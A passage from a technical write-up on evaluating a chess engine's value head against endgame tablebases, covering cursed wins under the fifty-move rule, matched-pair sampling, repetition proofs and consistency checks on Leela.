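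Endings with two minor pieces can supply enough matched positions. Two bishops against two knights, for example, has about 142 million cursed wins with the attacker to move, and roughly as many true wins. If the difference in win probability within a pair has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 400 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.015, which is precise enough to detect a gap of a few percentage points. The pairs should come from different lines of play, because neighbouring positions are nearly duplicates.

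The longest cursed wins have no true wins to match them. In that ending, the longest mate with White to move is 211 plies if the fifty-move rule is ignored, and only 11 positions have it. With the rule applied and the clock at zero, the longest is 179 plies. DTM50 is never smaller than DTM, so every win with a DTM above 179 must be cursed. Sampling therefore has to stay in the range where both kinds of win occur.

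Tablebases ignore repetition, but this is harmless in a game that begins at the test position. Seven gives a proof that accounts for the clock. Under a suitable winning strategy, every quiet move leads to a position with a higher H(P). If a position occurred twice, its H(P) would have to be higher than itself, which is impossible. Captures and pawn moves are irreversible, so they cannot occur between two appearances of the same position. In Haworth's line from the example with a DTZ50 of 56, H(P) rises from 44 at the start to 46 after two plies and 49 after five.

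The proof doesn't help if the network reacts to an artificial history, such as eight copies of the same board with a clock of 44. Jenner and colleagues' history-free version of Leela, which Cruz also used, avoids this problem. Before running the sweep, though, one should confirm that its input still includes the clock.

The most serious objection is that the head may be forecasting its own games, so a mismatch may come from the choice of metric rather than an error by the network. The contrast sets reduce this problem because each metric has to fit the whole pattern, including the pairs where it predicts no difference. Playing out the positions gives the results that such a forecast should match.

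Some of the older consistency checks also help here because they hold under either interpretation. A forced move gives the player no chance to go wrong, so it should not change the value under perfect or fallible play, provided that the clock advances by one ply as usual. A difference across a forced move is therefore an error whichever metric one prefers. The recommended-move check, however, depends on the interpretation. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* assumes that engines are meant to measure the outcome under optimal play, so playing the strongest move should hardly change the value. In one puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues analyse, Leela gives a 12.3% chance of winning before the right move and 100.0% after it, which is clearly an error only if the head is meant to assume best play.
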